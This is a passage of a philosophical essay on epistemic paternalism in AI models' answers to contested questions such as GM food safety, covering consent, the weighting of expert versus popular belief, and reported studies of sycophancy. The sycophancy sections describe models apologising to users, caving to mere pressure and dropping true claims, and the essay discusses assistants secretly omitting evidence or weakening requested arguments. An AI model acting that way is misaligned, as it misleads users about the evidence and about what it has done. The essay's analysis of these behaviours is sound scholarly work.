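Philosophers have often treated giving people reasons as the respectful alternative to paternalism. Cholbi (2016) cites passages where Mill rules out compulsion and control as ways of changing what people do, but allows reasoning, persuading and entreating. An answer that gives an expert-rejected belief less credit uses only the means Mill allowed.

Tsai (2014) argues in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism* that offering someone reasons can be paternalistic if it is motivated by distrust of their agency, conveys that distrust, and intrudes on something that is theirs to decide. In one example, a father wants his daughter to go to law school instead of studying philosophy. He doubts that she will make the right decision, so he overwhelms her with reasons to study law, all of which may be good.

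An assistant's answer can interfere with a user's inquiry partly because it comes so early. On Tsai's view, as Mitchell and Douglas explain it, advice that comes too early interferes with a person's own engagement with the reasons and suggests that they couldn't have worked things out for themselves. For the same reason, a teacher may withhold their opinion until the class has had time to think. An assistant replies within seconds, so a user who might have spent ten minutes wondering how anyone would find out whether a food was harmful reads the experts' reasons first. The user can still access and collect any evidence they like, but the assistant may have done the evaluating for them.

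Declining to give equal credit interferes with some users' inquiries, but not all. Simpson (2022), in *Norms of Inquiry, Student-Led Learning, and Epistemic Paternalism*, argues that people's interests and temperament affect whether they would do better, at a given moment, to gather more evidence or to think about what they already have. A student planning an essay may want to think first, while someone reading a label in a supermarket probably doesn't. An assistant can reduce the interference by explaining the evidence before giving its verdict, or by asking the student whether they want a verdict yet.

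The other parts of Tsai's objection apply less well to GM food. The father intrudes because his daughter's career is hers to choose. Users can likewise choose whether to eat GM food, but not whether it is safe. An assistant that concludes "so there is no reason for you to avoid it" goes beyond the question of safety, since people also avoid foods for unrelated reasons.

In *Can Rational Persuasion Be Epistemically Paternalistic?*, Bondy (2024) replies that Tsai's central case falls short of ideal rational persuasion. Galley (2026), in *The Ethics of Persuasion*, similarly argues that Tsai's examples depend on factors beyond the giving of reasons itself. In the father's case, that factor seems to be the number of reasons he gives. An assistant could make the same mistake by answering a one-line question with summaries of twenty studies, but three sentences of explanation are unlikely to overwhelm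 anyone.

Distrust can also lead people to say nothing. Galley imagines a professor, on his way to lecture about vaccine misinformation, who meets a pregnant waitress planning to refuse all vaccines for her child. He has the evidence ready but keeps it to himself because he decides she is incapable of weighing it. Galley thinks the professor treats her paternalistically, because his distrust of her reasoning stops him from trying to persuade her. A developer would show the same attitude if it chose refusals or equal-credit answers because it thought GM sceptics couldn't follow an argument. Galley's claim is about moral and political disagreements, including the factual disputes within them, so it may not cover a user who only wants to know about allergies. But it does mean that distrust can't be an objection only to the weighted answer.

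It also matters whom the distrust is directed at. In *Paternalism and Intimate Relationships*, Tsai contrasts an official who says that Americans need to save more money with a partner who says that *you* do. The partner's remark is more insulting because it singles you out, whereas people object to paternalistic government policies mostly because the policies limit what they can do. A developer's rule about GM food isn't aimed at anyone in particular, so it is more like the official's remark. Tsai's objection would be much stronger if the assistant decided from earlier conversations that a particular user was gullible and gave them a firmer verdict than it gave others.

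For some people, distrust of GM food is part of how they see themselves, as it might be for an organic farmer. Marshall, in *Political Persuasion is Prima Facie Disrespectful*, argues that there is a presumption against trying to change beliefs that people hold largely for personal reasons and regard as evidence of their own good judgment. On this view, ignoring the personal reasons is insensitive, raising them openly is uncivil, and working on them covertly is manipulative. But Marshall counts giving reasons as persuasion only if the aim is to change someone's mind significantly. An assistant can report the evidence to whoever asks without having that aim. Marshall's presumption would apply if the developer had designed the reply to win over organic farmers.

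### Giving a verdict as testimony

The best defence of the weighted answer is that people tell each other what the evidence supports all the time, and nobody calls it interference. When a meteorologist forecasts rain, you have a new reason to expect it, and you are still free to look out of the window. Mitchell and Douglas also describe a climate expert who tries to change a sceptic's mind by reviewing the evidence on both sides even-handedly. The expert is confident that the evidence is strong enough without exaggeration. An assistant does something very similar when it gives a weighted answer on GM food.

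Fleisje (2023), in *Paternalistic persuasion*, tries to identify when a professional opinion becomes pressure, using recorded conversations between doctors and patients at a Norwegian hospital. In one, a doctor recommends a caesarean to a pregnant woman at risk of a ruptured uterus but makes clear that the decision is hers. Fleisje doesn't consider this paternalistic, and thinks it would still have been a recommendation if the doctor had given no reasons. Convincing a patient, so that the doctor's arguments make them want the treatment, isn't generally paternalistic either. Fleisje uses "persuading" only for cases where the patient gives in without changing their mind. In another conversation, a man who dreads the needle keeps asking for a general anaesthetic, and the doctor keeps arguing until he hesitantly agrees to a spinal block.

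A weighted answer to a question about GM food is a recommendation about what to believe. If the user replies that they still don't trust GM food and would like a GM-free recipe, the assistant can give them the recipe without further comment. If it repeats the experts' verdict under every recipe, it starts to resemble the second doctor, and the user may say "fine" without having changed their mind. Galley warns against an "authoritative air", which a speaker can have when they expect listeners to appreciate their reasons but leave them no room to argue back. A user who objects that the studies were too short deserves a reply about the length of the studies, since hearing again that scientists agree would not help much.

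The experts' verdict is also evidence. Someone who reads summaries of ten feeding studies may not know what to make of them, and would learn something from hearing what toxicologists conclude from the research as a whole. An assistant that leaves out this conclusion so that users can think for themselves is therefore withholding evidence, which is the kind of interference Goldman originally had in mind. People who want the assistant only to list the considerations can't assume that this avoids interfering with the user's inquiry.

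Defenders of the weighted answer may add that users, unlike jurors, can always look elsewhere. This is true, but it would excuse a one-sided answer just as well. People only look for something if they suspect it exists. A user who has read a weighted answer knows what the worries are and can search for "GM food allergies" if the reply seems too brief, but one who has read only "yes, it is safe" may not know there is anything to search for.

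### Why some steering is unavoidable

All this may seem to assume that there is a neutral answer, and that an assistant interferes by departing from it. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein raised a similar problem about choices in *Nudge*. They define a nudge as something that predictably changes what people choose without forbidding any option or significantly changing the incentives. A cafeteria manager has to put some dish first, and its position will affect what people eat, so the manager can't avoid influencing them. An assistant likewise has to begin its reply with something and decide how many words to give each point.

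An equal-credit answer also steers the user, and defenders of either answer can make the other look manipulative by choosing a different baseline. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user starts with a credence of 0.40 that GM food is safe and would reach 0.90 after a month with the research. An equal-credit answer would bring them to 0.50 and a weighted answer to 0.85. The weighted answer moves them further from their starting credence, by 0.45 against 0.10, but leaves them closer to the credence they would have reached through the research, 0.05 away against 0.40.

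Thaler and Sunstein use "paternalism" so broadly that one might conclude every answer interferes. *Escaping Paternalism Book Club Part 5* quotes critics who say that Sunstein calls GPS an "iconic nudge" and a form of paternalism about means, and that Thaler counts giving someone accurate directions to the subway as paternalism. The critics ask whether consulting a map would be paternalism too, since a map also simplifies things to help people find their way. If directions to the subway are paternalistic, then so is a weighted answer about GM food, but calling the answer paternalistic in that sense isn't much of a criticism.

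It seems that every answer influences the user but none has to interfere with their inquiry. Ahlstrom-Vij's definition is about constraint, and users can still inquire freely when one accurate paragraph comes before another. Joshi similarly says that in science communication, framing an issue to connect with the audience's values isn't paternalistic in itself, but suppressing evidence that those values make unwelcome may be. An assistant could therefore begin with farming when talking to a farmer, as long as it still mentioned the soybean.

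An assistant has to present information in some order, but that doesn't justify every order. *When do nudges undermine voluntary consent?* suggests comparing a person's deliberation with what it would have been without the influence. In one of its examples, a person would have been subject to confirmation bias anyway, while in another, someone introduces biases that would otherwise have played no part. Users always read something first, so an assistant that puts the evidence before the verdict for clarity doesn't make their deliberation worse. A developer that tested fifty versions of the reply and kept the one that shifted GM sceptics' views the most would have a weaker defence, because it would be deliberately exploiting users' biases. An equal-credit answer can also fail this comparison, since it may be the only reason a user falsely believes that the evidence is evenly divided.

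### Grading the four answers

The weighted answer interferes least. When someone asks whether GM food is safe, it arguably doesn't interfere at all, because the user gets the reasons on both sides and can do what they like with them. The answer also passes Breakey's "sunlight test", which a practice fails if it works only when the other person doesn't understand what is going on. The assistant could explain why it gives the experts more credit, and the reply would be no less convincing. It still has the drawback Tsai identifies, that the user gets a verdict before thinking about the question. The assistant would interfere more if it gave a weak version of the popular view, pressed its verdict on someone who wanted a recipe, or gave a verdict to a user who had asked for the studies alone. *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect* (2017), a reply to Tsai, holds that objectionable persuasion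 is wrong because it goes against the person's will, and the last case would be a clear example.

A refusal interferes slightly more, since the assistant withholds information it could easily have given. But it does so openly, and the user knows to try somewhere else. Someone who cares strongly about working things out alone might even consider it the least intrusive of the four. In practice, though, refusals often do more than withhold information. If the assistant says it can't comment because the subject is controversial, the user may infer that toxicologists are divided, and the assistant will have given them no evidence to correct that impression.

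The equal-credit answer interferes to a moderate degree. It fails Joshi's standard of a representative summary because it leaves out how the evidence compares overall, which is what the user most needs to evaluate it. It also does poorly on the sunlight test, because a user who learned that the lists were equal as a matter of policy would stop treating their length as a sign that the question is open. Developers may prefer such answers to avoid seeming partisan, in which case the interference isn't *paternalistic*, but it still leaves the user just as poorly informed.

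The one-sided answer can interfere most, depending on what it leaves out. It interferes very little if it gives all the important evidence, including the soybean, and omits only the fact that many people are worried. If the assistant leaves out the soybean to make sure the user reaches the experts' conclusion, it is acting like Goldman's judge, except that jurors know evidence may be missing and the user doesn't. The case is different if the user asked for a simple yes or no, because they chose to do without the details.

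## What users ask for, and when that counts as consent

An interference is epistemically paternalistic only if the person hasn't agreed to it. Users rarely tell an assistant what they agree to, so their requests are the main evidence of their consent. Philosophers also disagree about whether the person's agreement matters, or only whether anyone consulted them.

### Consulting someone and getting their consent

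For an interference to count as epistemic paternalism, Ahlstrom-Vij and Bullock require that the interferer didn't consult the person, whereas Jackson requires that the person didn't consent. Suppose someone asks how you'd feel about being threatened until you form a certain belief. You say you don't want them to do it, and they go ahead. Because they consulted you, this isn't epistemic paternalism by the letter of Ahlstrom-Vij and Bullock's older definition, though it seems to be a bad case of it.

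On Croce's more generous reading of the older condition, the interferer either doesn't ask for the person's opinion or knows it and disregards it. This reading covers Jackson's example and fits Bullock's explanation that paternalism fails to treat someone as an authority on whether others should interfere with them.

The two versions still give different results when the person agrees. Suppose a developer makes its assistant give a verdict on GM food whatever the user wants, and a particular user wants one. The developer has acted without regard to this user's wishes, which seems to be enough for paternalism on Croce's reading. On Jackson's version the developer has not been paternalistic towards this user, which seems the better result, since the user could hardly complain about getting what they asked for. Her version also suits AI assistants because a request can show what a user has agreed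 to even if nobody consulted them.

### A plain factual question

Someone who asks whether GM food is safe to eat has agreed to hear an answer, including what experts think and probably a brief explanation of why. They haven't agreed to every method of getting them to the truth. Simpson imagines that you overhear a woman in a library say she is looking for books on the Vietnam War. You know the subject well and notice an unreliable book on the shelf, so you hide it in your bag until she leaves. This may help her learn about the war, but she never agreed to let you choose her books. An assistant does much the same if it deliberately leaves the soybean with the nut allergen out of its answer about GM food.

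Simpson adds that the unreliable book might have been a good introduction to a neighbouring subject that the reader would have found more interesting. Likewise, a user who asks about safety may want to know whether anyone would catch a dangerous crop before it reached the shops, and the soybean is useful evidence about that. Simpson proposes consulting people as their inquiry develops, which turns the interference into collaboration. An assistant can do this by offering to go through the studies. Asking permission before every answer would be tiresome, though, and a short weighted answer is a reasonable guess at what someone holding a packet of tortilla chips wants.

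### The strongest case for the popular view

A user who asks for the best case against GM food has knowingly agreed to a one-sided answer. It is less clear whether the assistant may add that experts reject the case. *Pander Score* (2026), which measures how far models defer to users' opinions, separates prompts that seek an answer from prompts that tell the model to do something. It includes the second kind only where the model should clearly question what the request assumes, for example because the user's goals depend on an accurate answer.

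A student preparing for a debate needs a persuasive speech, and the speech can be good whether or not GM food is safe. A parent who thinks GM maize caused their child's rash, and wants the case written up for a doctor, needs to know whether it did. A sentence about the experts' view would help the parent, even though they didn't ask for it.

The extra sentence is a small intrusion on the student, but it would be a larger one if they had asked to find the rebuttals alone. Croce describes a young mathematician, Joseph, who follows his supervisor's advice to work through a famous solved problem as if it were unsolved. A week later the supervisor, who has forgotten her advice, stops at his desk and tells him the solution before he can say a word. She means to help him, and Croce counts her action as epistemic paternalism.

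A worse breach would be to accept the request but, without telling the user, write a weak case so that nobody finds it convincing. The user agreed to go without the other side's arguments, but still asked for the best arguments for this side. If the developer wanted to protect the user from error, weakening the case is epistemic paternalism even in Goldman's narrow sense. An assistant that won't write a strong case should tell the user.

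### A request to treat both views as equally credible

A user who asks for equal treatment of both sides may want equal space, such as five points each. The assistant can provide that while mentioning that the evidence isn't equal. The user may instead want the assistant to present the evidence for each side as equally good, which it can't do without misleading them.

The choice of definition matters most here. The user has made their wishes clear, so someone who took the non-consultation condition literally could say that the assistant has in effect consulted them, and that a weighted answer can't be paternalistic. On Jackson's condition, the user has plainly not consented to a weighted answer. However, paternalism also requires interference. People have authority over what they read and conclude, but not over what somebody else will vouch for. An accountant who refuses to say a risky investment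 is as safe as a savings account leaves the client free to investigate it.

A request not to hear something is different. In *Epistemic Paternalism, Personal Sovereignty, and One's Own Good*, Croce (2020) describes Sarah, who grew up in a community that believes conspiracy theories about the CIA. Sarah asks her friend Mary to avoid the subject, but Mary invites her to dinner and shows her the counter-evidence. Croce thinks this is paternalistic but justified. Mary could have respected the request without saying anything false by talking about something else.

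A user who asks for each side's arguments without the assistant's verdict is making a request like Sarah's. If the assistant gives its verdict anyway, it interferes with the user, though only mildly. The assistant can comply honestly by noting once that it left out its assessment at the user's request. The user then knows why the two lists look equal, and is much less likely to be misled by them than someone who gets an equal-credit answer by default.

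### Repeated disagreement after a weighted answer

A user who reads a weighted answer and replies "I don't believe that" hasn't asked the assistant to change its verdict. If anything, they have invited it to continue the argument, and they can withdraw the invitation by changing the subject. What assistants actually do at this point varies a good deal. Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, tested 14 models with six types of challenge:

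| Type of challenge | What the user disputes | Used after |
|---|---|---|
| Factual correction | Whether the claim is true | Facts |
| Evidence or source | The grounds for the claim | Facts, explanations, advice |
| Competence | The model's knowledge or reasoning | Facts, explanations, advice |
| Established knowledge | Whether the claim fits the consensus in the field | Explanations, advice |
| Role | The model's right to give advice | Advice |
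| Accountability | Whether the advice could do harm | Advice |

The researchers wrote 210 questions on seven subjects, including health and science. Each model answered a question, received a mild, medium or strong challenge, and replied. This produced 2,310 scenarios and 32,340 replies. Another language model then labelled each reply according to what happened to the original claim, whose authority the reply relied on, how it handled the disagreement socially, and what support it offered.

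The models kept their original claim in 65 per cent of replies, softened it in 18 per cent, dropped it in 15 per cent and replaced it with another in 1.5 per cent. But they validated the user, such as by apologising or praising the objection, in 85 per cent of replies, and openly pushed back in 2 per cent. About a third of replies contained an explicit apology, and 59 per cent of those still kept the claim. One reply told the user they were right and apologised for the error, but repeated that the Berlin Wall fell in 1989. A user who reads an apology may reasonably think that the assistant has corrected itself.

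GPT-5.2 dropped its claim in 0.8 per cent of replies, while a small DeepSeek model did so in 40 per cent. After a challenge, models referred the user to an outside expert or source in 6 per cent of replies about facts, but in 57 per cent of replies giving health advice. Someone who disputes an answer to "should I give my baby GM soya?" is therefore much more likely to be advised to see a doctor than someone who disputes a plain claim about safety.

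These figures don't measure how often the models were right to keep their claims. Judging by the study's design, 1,050 of the 2,310 scenarios concerned advice, where there may be no single correct answer. On the factual questions, about 96 per cent of the first answers were correct, so dropping a claim there usually meant dropping a true one. The labelling model and a human agreed only 71 per cent of the time on what had happened to the claim, mostly because degrees of revision are hard to tell apart. The challenges came from templates, and newer models have since replaced the strongest ones in the study. Each conversation contained only one challenge, so the results cover only how models react to a user's first objection.

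### Standing firm and giving way

Whether an assistant should change its answer depends on what the user has added. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) distinguishes pressure messages, which express disagreement without new information, from evidence messages, which provide new information. Sycophancy means giving in to pressure messages. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) describes it as moving further towards the user's belief than that belief's value as evidence justifies.

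Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assistant starts with a credence of 0.95 that GM food is safe, or odds of 19 to 1. The user says they don't believe it. Plenty of people would say this whether or not GM food was safe, so the odds should hardly move. If the assistant let each repetition halve the odds, five repetitions would take them to 19 to 32, a credence of 0.37, and the user would have talked it out of a true belief without mentioning a study. If a new feeding trial found harm, and that result was ten times as likely if GM food were unsafe, the odds should fall to 19 to 10, a credence of 0.66, and the assistant ought to say that it is less confident.

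AI models sometimes change their answers under pressure alone. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), asking "Are you sure?" changed between 4 and 11 per cent of answers, and asserting something false changed between 15 and 34 per cent. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) reports that, under pushback, models that write out their reasoning before answering often reasoned correctly to the end but still switched to a wrong answer.

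The user didn't agree to the assistant giving way like this, though it may look like respect for their wishes. They wanted to find out whether their objection was any good, and now they believe it was. Never changing the answer would be no better. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* found that reducing sycophancy without deciding how much weight users' information deserves makes models less responsive to context in general. A GM sceptic with a real study would then get the same reply as one who only repeats the objection.

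In longer conversations, tone also becomes a problem. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) had a simulated user press eight models over five messages in each of 500 scenarios. The models tended to give way, or to become cold and dismissive when instructed to put accuracy first. The scenarios were unusually hard because the researchers preferred ones that another model had already handled badly. Their scoring rules are still useful for the GM case. Under these rules, a model should hold a supported position when the user insists or is distressed, revise it when the user brings relevant facts, and leave personal decisions, such as what to cook, to the user.

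### A lesson for pupils who have asked for nothing

Suppose a teacher asks an assistant for a lesson that gives equal time to the claims that GM food is safe and that it is dangerous. The teacher has agreed to receive the lesson, but the pupils who will learn from it haven't agreed to anything. Jackson thinks enrolment might count as consent for university students, but it can't for schoolchildren, because they have to attend and don't choose the syllabus.

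Interfering with the pupils would probably be soft paternalism in Bullock's sense, but Croce doubts that competence to direct one's own inquiry clearly separates soft from hard paternalism in education. He imagines a brilliant MIT student whose professor doesn't reveal that a problem already has a solution. The student is an adult, but he can't judge whether he would learn more by seeing the solution or by struggling without it. If that makes him incompetent in the relevant sense, almost anyone who asks about toxicology is incompetent too, and developers could excuse a great deal of interference by calling it soft.

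If the assistant declines to write the lesson as requested, it restricts the teacher to benefit the pupils, which Bullock calls indirect interference. This may not interfere with the teacher's *inquiry*, since the teacher wants classroom material and may already know what the experts think. But a lesson that implies the evidence is evenly divided would mislead the pupils, and the teacher can't consent to that for them by asking for the lesson.

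There may be a good reason for the request, such as wanting pupils to practise weighing evidence. The assistant could then write a lesson, with notes for the teacher, that presents both cases first and the experts' verdict at the end. This is much easier to defend than leaving the verdict out.

### Terms of use, published rules and settings

Developers might look for consent outside the user's request, for example in the terms of use. Jackson's point about enrolment is probably the nearest parallel. Students who enrol expect the lecturer to select the reading, and users who accept an assistant's terms can likewise expect it to select and summarise information. But accepting the terms does not seem to cover an undisclosed policy of leaving out alarming studies, because users need some idea of what they are agreeing to.

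Consent also stops counting when a person changes their mind. Bullock describes Daphne, who agrees to a genetic test that will show whether her children could have Tay-Sachs disease. She then becomes pregnant and decides she doesn't want to know the result. The result is good news, and Bullock thinks telling her would probably be justified because it would do her more good than harm, not because she once agreed to the test. A user who accepted an assistant's terms last year and now asks for the studies without a verdict has changed their mind in the same way.

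When companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic publish their rules, outsiders can criticise them and users who read them can decide whether to accept them. Users who haven't read the rules haven't agreed to them. Croce notes that the philosopher Joel Feinberg would not call a coercive rule paternalistic if the people it restricts had approved it. OpenAI's exercise with about 1,000 people doesn't meet this standard for everyone else, because one user can't give approval on another's behalf.

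A setting that lets users switch from weighted answers, the default, to evidence without a verdict can come closer to real consent. Some kind of answer has to be the default, and Jackson thinks nudges like this may be the rare case of epistemic paternalism that is clearly justified. But leaving the default alone shows agreement only if the user knows about the alternative and can easily choose it. Even then, the choice covers only the person who made it. If a parent switches off verdicts on a shared tablet, the child who uses it next has not agreed to that.

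### What users would agree to if they knew more

A developer could also argue that users *would* consent if they understood the reasons for its policy. Simpson quotes Ahlstrom-Vij making a related point about school, that many people who found their lessons irrelevant later see that they were worthwhile. Simpson replies that we would need to know how many people look back with frustration instead, and whether they appreciate teaching more when it is less paternalistic.

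A correct guess about what someone wants may not amount to consent. Bullock imagines playing physics lectures to you in your sleep so that you learn quantum mechanics without noticing. Bullock thinks you could rightly complain even if you wanted to learn quantum mechanics, because wanting the knowledge doesn't mean agreeing to the method. On Croce's account, whether an interference is paternalistic doesn't depend on whether the person would have objected. Hypothetical consent may help justify an interference, but it doesn't mean the person agreed to it.

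Whether an imagined user would consent also depends on what they know. If they already know that GM food is safe, they may not mind an answer that leaves out the soybean, but the same reasoning would excuse almost any trick that ended in a true belief. It would be fairer to imagine someone who understands the policy but doesn't yet know the answer. Some people in that position would want the assistant to leave out studies that readers tend to overrate, just as some people ask their relatives to stop forwarding health scares. Others would rather see the studies with a warning. A weighted answer suits the second group and takes the first group only a few extra seconds to read, so it is the safer guess when the assistant can't ask.

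### When the business has fixed the setting

The case for consent is weakest when a business has chosen the kind of answer and the user can't see that it has. Suppose the organic grocer tells its shopping assistant to argue against GM food. A customer who asks whether GM corn is safe has agreed to an answer, and would reasonably expect an honest one, but hasn't agreed to let the grocer select the evidence. The customer also can't switch the setting off. The grocer's agreement with the developer doesn't change this, because the customer wasn't part of it.

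The grocer probably isn't a paternalist, since it wants to sell organic vegetables. A hospital that made its assistant leave out weak but frightening studies, to keep patients from misjudging them, would be a much clearer case of epistemic paternalism. The patient and the customer have the same complaint about consent, even though the hospital's motive is better.

A short notice would help. If the grocer's assistant says that it presents only the case for organic food, a customer who carries on has some idea of what they are accepting. A business that forbids the assistant to mention the setting prevents this. Secrecy matters less if the instruction is to give weighted answers, since the replies still include the verdict and the reasons for it. If a patient asks for the strongest case against GM food and the hospital has ruled that out, the assistant can say that it can't help with that here,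 which leaves the patient free to ask elsewhere.

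## What it counts for that most people hold a belief

An assistant that gives a popular belief little credit may be misjudging the evidence, whatever the user has agreed to. If half the adults in a country think GM food is bad for people's health, perhaps they have noticed something. In that case, an assistant that ignores them would be leaving out evidence, much as if it had left out a study.

People routinely treat each other's beliefs as evidence. In *Consensus Gentium*, the philosopher Thomas Kelly (2011) imagines believing that the recycling collection is tomorrow, then noticing that everyone else on the street has put their bins out today. Most of us would put ours out too, because the neighbours have probably checked and are unlikely to have all made the same mistake. Whether the public's distrust of GM food should also count as evidence depends on how people came to hold it.

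### Condorcet's jury theorem

The classic argument for trusting majorities is the jury theorem, which the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It applies when an odd number of people vote on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Each person must have the same probability of choosing correctly, and the votes must be independent, meaning that once you know the correct answer, knowing how one person voted doesn't help you predict another's vote. If each person is right more than half the time, the majority is more likely to be right than any one of them, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. If each person is right less than half the time, that chance falls towards zero as the group grows.

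If three people are each independently right 60 per cent of the time, all three will be right 21.6 per cent of the time and exactly two will be right 43.2 per cent of the time, so the majority will be right 64.8 per cent of the time. With 1,001 people who are each right only 51 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 74 per cent of the time, and with 10,001 it is right about 98 per cent of the time. If each person is right 49 per cent of the time, those last two figures fall to about 26 and 2 per cent.

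Pew found that 51 per cent of US adults think GM food is worse for health and 41 per cent see no difference. Among 1,000 adults, that would be 510 against 410, a margin of 100. If each person were independently right 51 per cent of the time, each vote for harm would multiply the odds that GM food is harmful by 51/49, and each vote for no difference would divide them by the same amount. Together, the votes would multiply the odds by about 55, which is strong evidence of harm. But if each person were right 49 per cent of the time, the same votes would divide the odds by about 55. The poll doesn't show which accuracy rate is closer to the truth, so an assistant needs some other reason to think that people are good judges of the question.

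### When one believer repeats another

The assumption of independence is even less realistic, since the people who answer polls talk to each other and read the same news. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a layperson can choose between experts who disagree, and gives two examples of why counting the people who hold a belief can mislead. In one, a guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes. In the other, you hear a rumour from four people who all accepted it uncritically. The guru's hundredth follower gives you no more reason to believe the doctrine than the first did, and neither does the fourth person to repeat the rumour.

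Goldman backs this up with probability theory. Suppose you want to know whether a claim, H, is true, and you learn that someone called X believes it. This should multiply your odds by a likelihood ratio, the probability that X would believe H if it were true divided by the probability that X would believe it if it were false. You then learn that Y believes H too. Y's belief multiplies your odds by a further ratio:

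P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is true) ÷ P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is false)

Once you know that X believes H, Y's belief in H adds evidence only if Y is more likely to believe H when it is true than when it is false. If Y believes everything X believes, both probabilities are 1, so their ratio is 1 and your odds don't change. The same happens if Y picks up 80 per cent of X's beliefs, whether they are true or false, because the ratio is then 0.8 divided by 0.8.

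Three people who think GM food is harmful might differ as follows, with invented numbers:

| Person | Chance of believing it if GM food is harmful | Chance if it is harmless | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A parent whose child got a rash after eating GM maize | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.5 |
| The parent's brother, who repeats the story | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1 |
| A neighbour who hears the story and then reads some studies | 0.80 | 0.50 | 1.6 |

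Together they multiply the odds by 2.4. Someone who began with a credence of 0.05 (odds of 1 to 19) that GM food is harmful should move to about 0.11. The credence should stay at 0.11 even if a thousand more relatives repeat the story as the brother did.

Most people are somewhere between the brother and a fully independent judge. Statisticians have a formula for a similar problem, in which the members of a sample resemble each other. If *n* people's errors have a correlation of *r*, they count as about n/(1+(n−1)r) independent people. This is *n* with no correlation and 1 with perfect correlation. With a correlation of only 0.1, 1,000 people count as about 10. The figure can never exceed 1/r, so at that correlation a whole country would also count as about 10.

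The formula was designed for averages, so it is only a rough guide here. Nobody knows the correct value of *r* for beliefs about GM food either. Still, the formula shows how fragile the earlier result was. If 1,000 people count as 10, the margin of 100 in Pew's survey shrinks to about 1, and the poll multiplies the odds of harm by about 1.04 instead of 55.

Agreement doesn't prove that people have copied each other. Barnett points out in *Belief Dependence* that two people who are each right five times in six will agree at least two-thirds of the time, simply because both are reliable. The relevant correlation is the one that remains once the correct answer is known.

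### The argument from common consent

Philosophers have argued about the value of popular belief mostly in connection with religion. Cicero and Calvin both held some version of the argument from common consent, on which widespread belief in God is evidence that God exists. These days, according to *The Common Consent Argument*, people are more likely to cite it as an example of the bandwagon fallacy than to take it seriously.

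Kelly argues that the popularity of a belief can be evidence for it, though other evidence may outweigh it. Whether it is evidence depends on whether the belief's truth is part of the best explanation of why so many people hold it. If ten people work on a hard sum and all get 138, the best explanation is probably that the answer is 138. If one of them did the sum and the others copied, the copying explains the agreement and, in Kelly's words, "the numbers drop out", meaning that the nine copied answers add no evidence.

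Kelly regards lack of independence as the best objection to the argument about God. A believer can point out in reply that peoples with little contact with one another came to believe in gods, and that many people who learned their religion from their parents had plenty of chances to abandon it later but didn't. Kelly finds the matter inconclusive.

Someone who distrusts GM food could make a similar argument, since people in many countries have distrusted it for years. But a fairly plausible rival explanation is that people everywhere are wary of unfamiliar food and of scientists altering what they eat. As Kelly notes, a plausible rival explanation weakens the evidence even before anyone has confirmed it. The belief's persistence is also weak evidence. People who avoid GM food never find out that it would have done them no harm, and people who eat it for twenty years can't tell whether it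 slightly raised their risk of some disease. If GM maize made people ill within the hour, though, the public would soon know. Public opinion is therefore decent evidence about sudden poisoning but poor evidence about the slow effects people mostly worry about.

Dismissing public opinion just because experts are better informed would also be wrong. Kelly gives the example of the quiz show *Who Wants to Be a Millionaire?*, where contestants could either poll the studio audience or phone the friend they thought most likely to know the answer. Polling the audience worked much better. But the audience members answered without consulting each other, and some had probably come across the answer somewhere, which few people will have done for a question like the long-term effects of GM soya.

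Mill thought that a "thinker" should give other people's opinions little weight and look at the reasons behind them instead. Kelly replies that even someone with all the reasons in front of them may have misjudged them, and that other people's conclusions are a check on this. AI models make mistakes too, so even an assistant that has read all the research has a reason to look at the studies again when it disagrees with a large number of people. The check is more useful when those people have looked at the studies themselves.

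### Whether experts are just repeating each other

A sceptic can turn Goldman's argument against the experts. Toxicologists read the same textbooks and journals. Many of the members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science who told Pew that GM food is safe are from other fields and have presumably taken a colleague's word for it. Goldman thinks that people in the same discipline very often share influences, and that a layperson shouldn't assume they are independent. If the errors of 1,000 toxicologists have a correlation of 0.1, they too count as only about 10 independent toxicologists.

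Agreement among ten good judges is much stronger evidence than agreement among ten poor ones. When ten independent people agree on a belief, their agreement multiplies the odds that it is true by about 58 if each person is right 60 per cent of the time, but by only about 1.5 if each is right 51 per cent of the time.

Philosophers have also questioned whether copied opinions are worthless. Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, accepts that judging by how many people hold a view is often a bad idea, but denies that Goldman's principle about dependent opinions always holds. Alexandra (2014), in *What to Believe Now*, a review of Coady's later book of that name, explains why using climate change. Suppose most climate scientists merely accept what a few colleagues have found. Their choice of whom to believe is still informative, because they know the field well enough to tell which colleagues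 are likely to be right, an ability Coady calls meta-expertise. Scientists in other fields have some of this ability because they understand scientific method, so the physicist who trusts toxicologists about GM food is a better guide than the brother who repeats the story about the rash.

Jennifer Lackey rejects most philosophers' assumption that several people who disagree with you count for more than one only if their beliefs are independent (Christensen and Lackey 2013, *Introduction*). *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, by Alves and Posselt, illustrates part of her case with two experts who separately read the same new book and accept its conclusion. A layperson who hears from both has more reason to accept the conclusion than one who hears from either alone, because each expert would have used their own knowledge to assess the book.

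Barnett presents Lackey's main argument through a logic exam in which Chad copies Beth's answer. If Chad copies blindly, his answer adds nothing to hers, but Lackey would say he is too irrational to count as Beth's equal. If he copies responsibly, he has either checked the answer or satisfied himself that Beth is reliable, so his agreement adds something.

This seems to me more a refinement of Goldman's argument than a refutation. Suppose Beth is right five times in six, which is odds of 5 to 1, and Chad reviews her answers. He agrees whenever she is right and catches half of her mistakes, so his agreement has a likelihood ratio of 2 and raises the odds to 10 to 1. Goldman's formula predicts this increase, since Chad is more likely to agree when the answer is correct. Goldman had also allowed that an opinion partly dependent on someone else's can still add evidence, provided its holder thought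 critically about the other person's reasons.

Barnett also shows that people's opinions can be dependent even if the people have never met. In his example, one woman judges the sex of chickens by their head movements, while millions of others judge it by their strut. Both methods are right 90 per cent of the time, and nobody ever misapplies them. If the woman calls a chicken female and the millions call it male, you should consider the two equally likely. The millions were bound to agree with each other, so together they count as one person. Likewise, if every toxicologist relied on the same short feeding trial, the agreement of a thousand of them would be little more evidence than the trial itself.

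### What makes expert agreement informative

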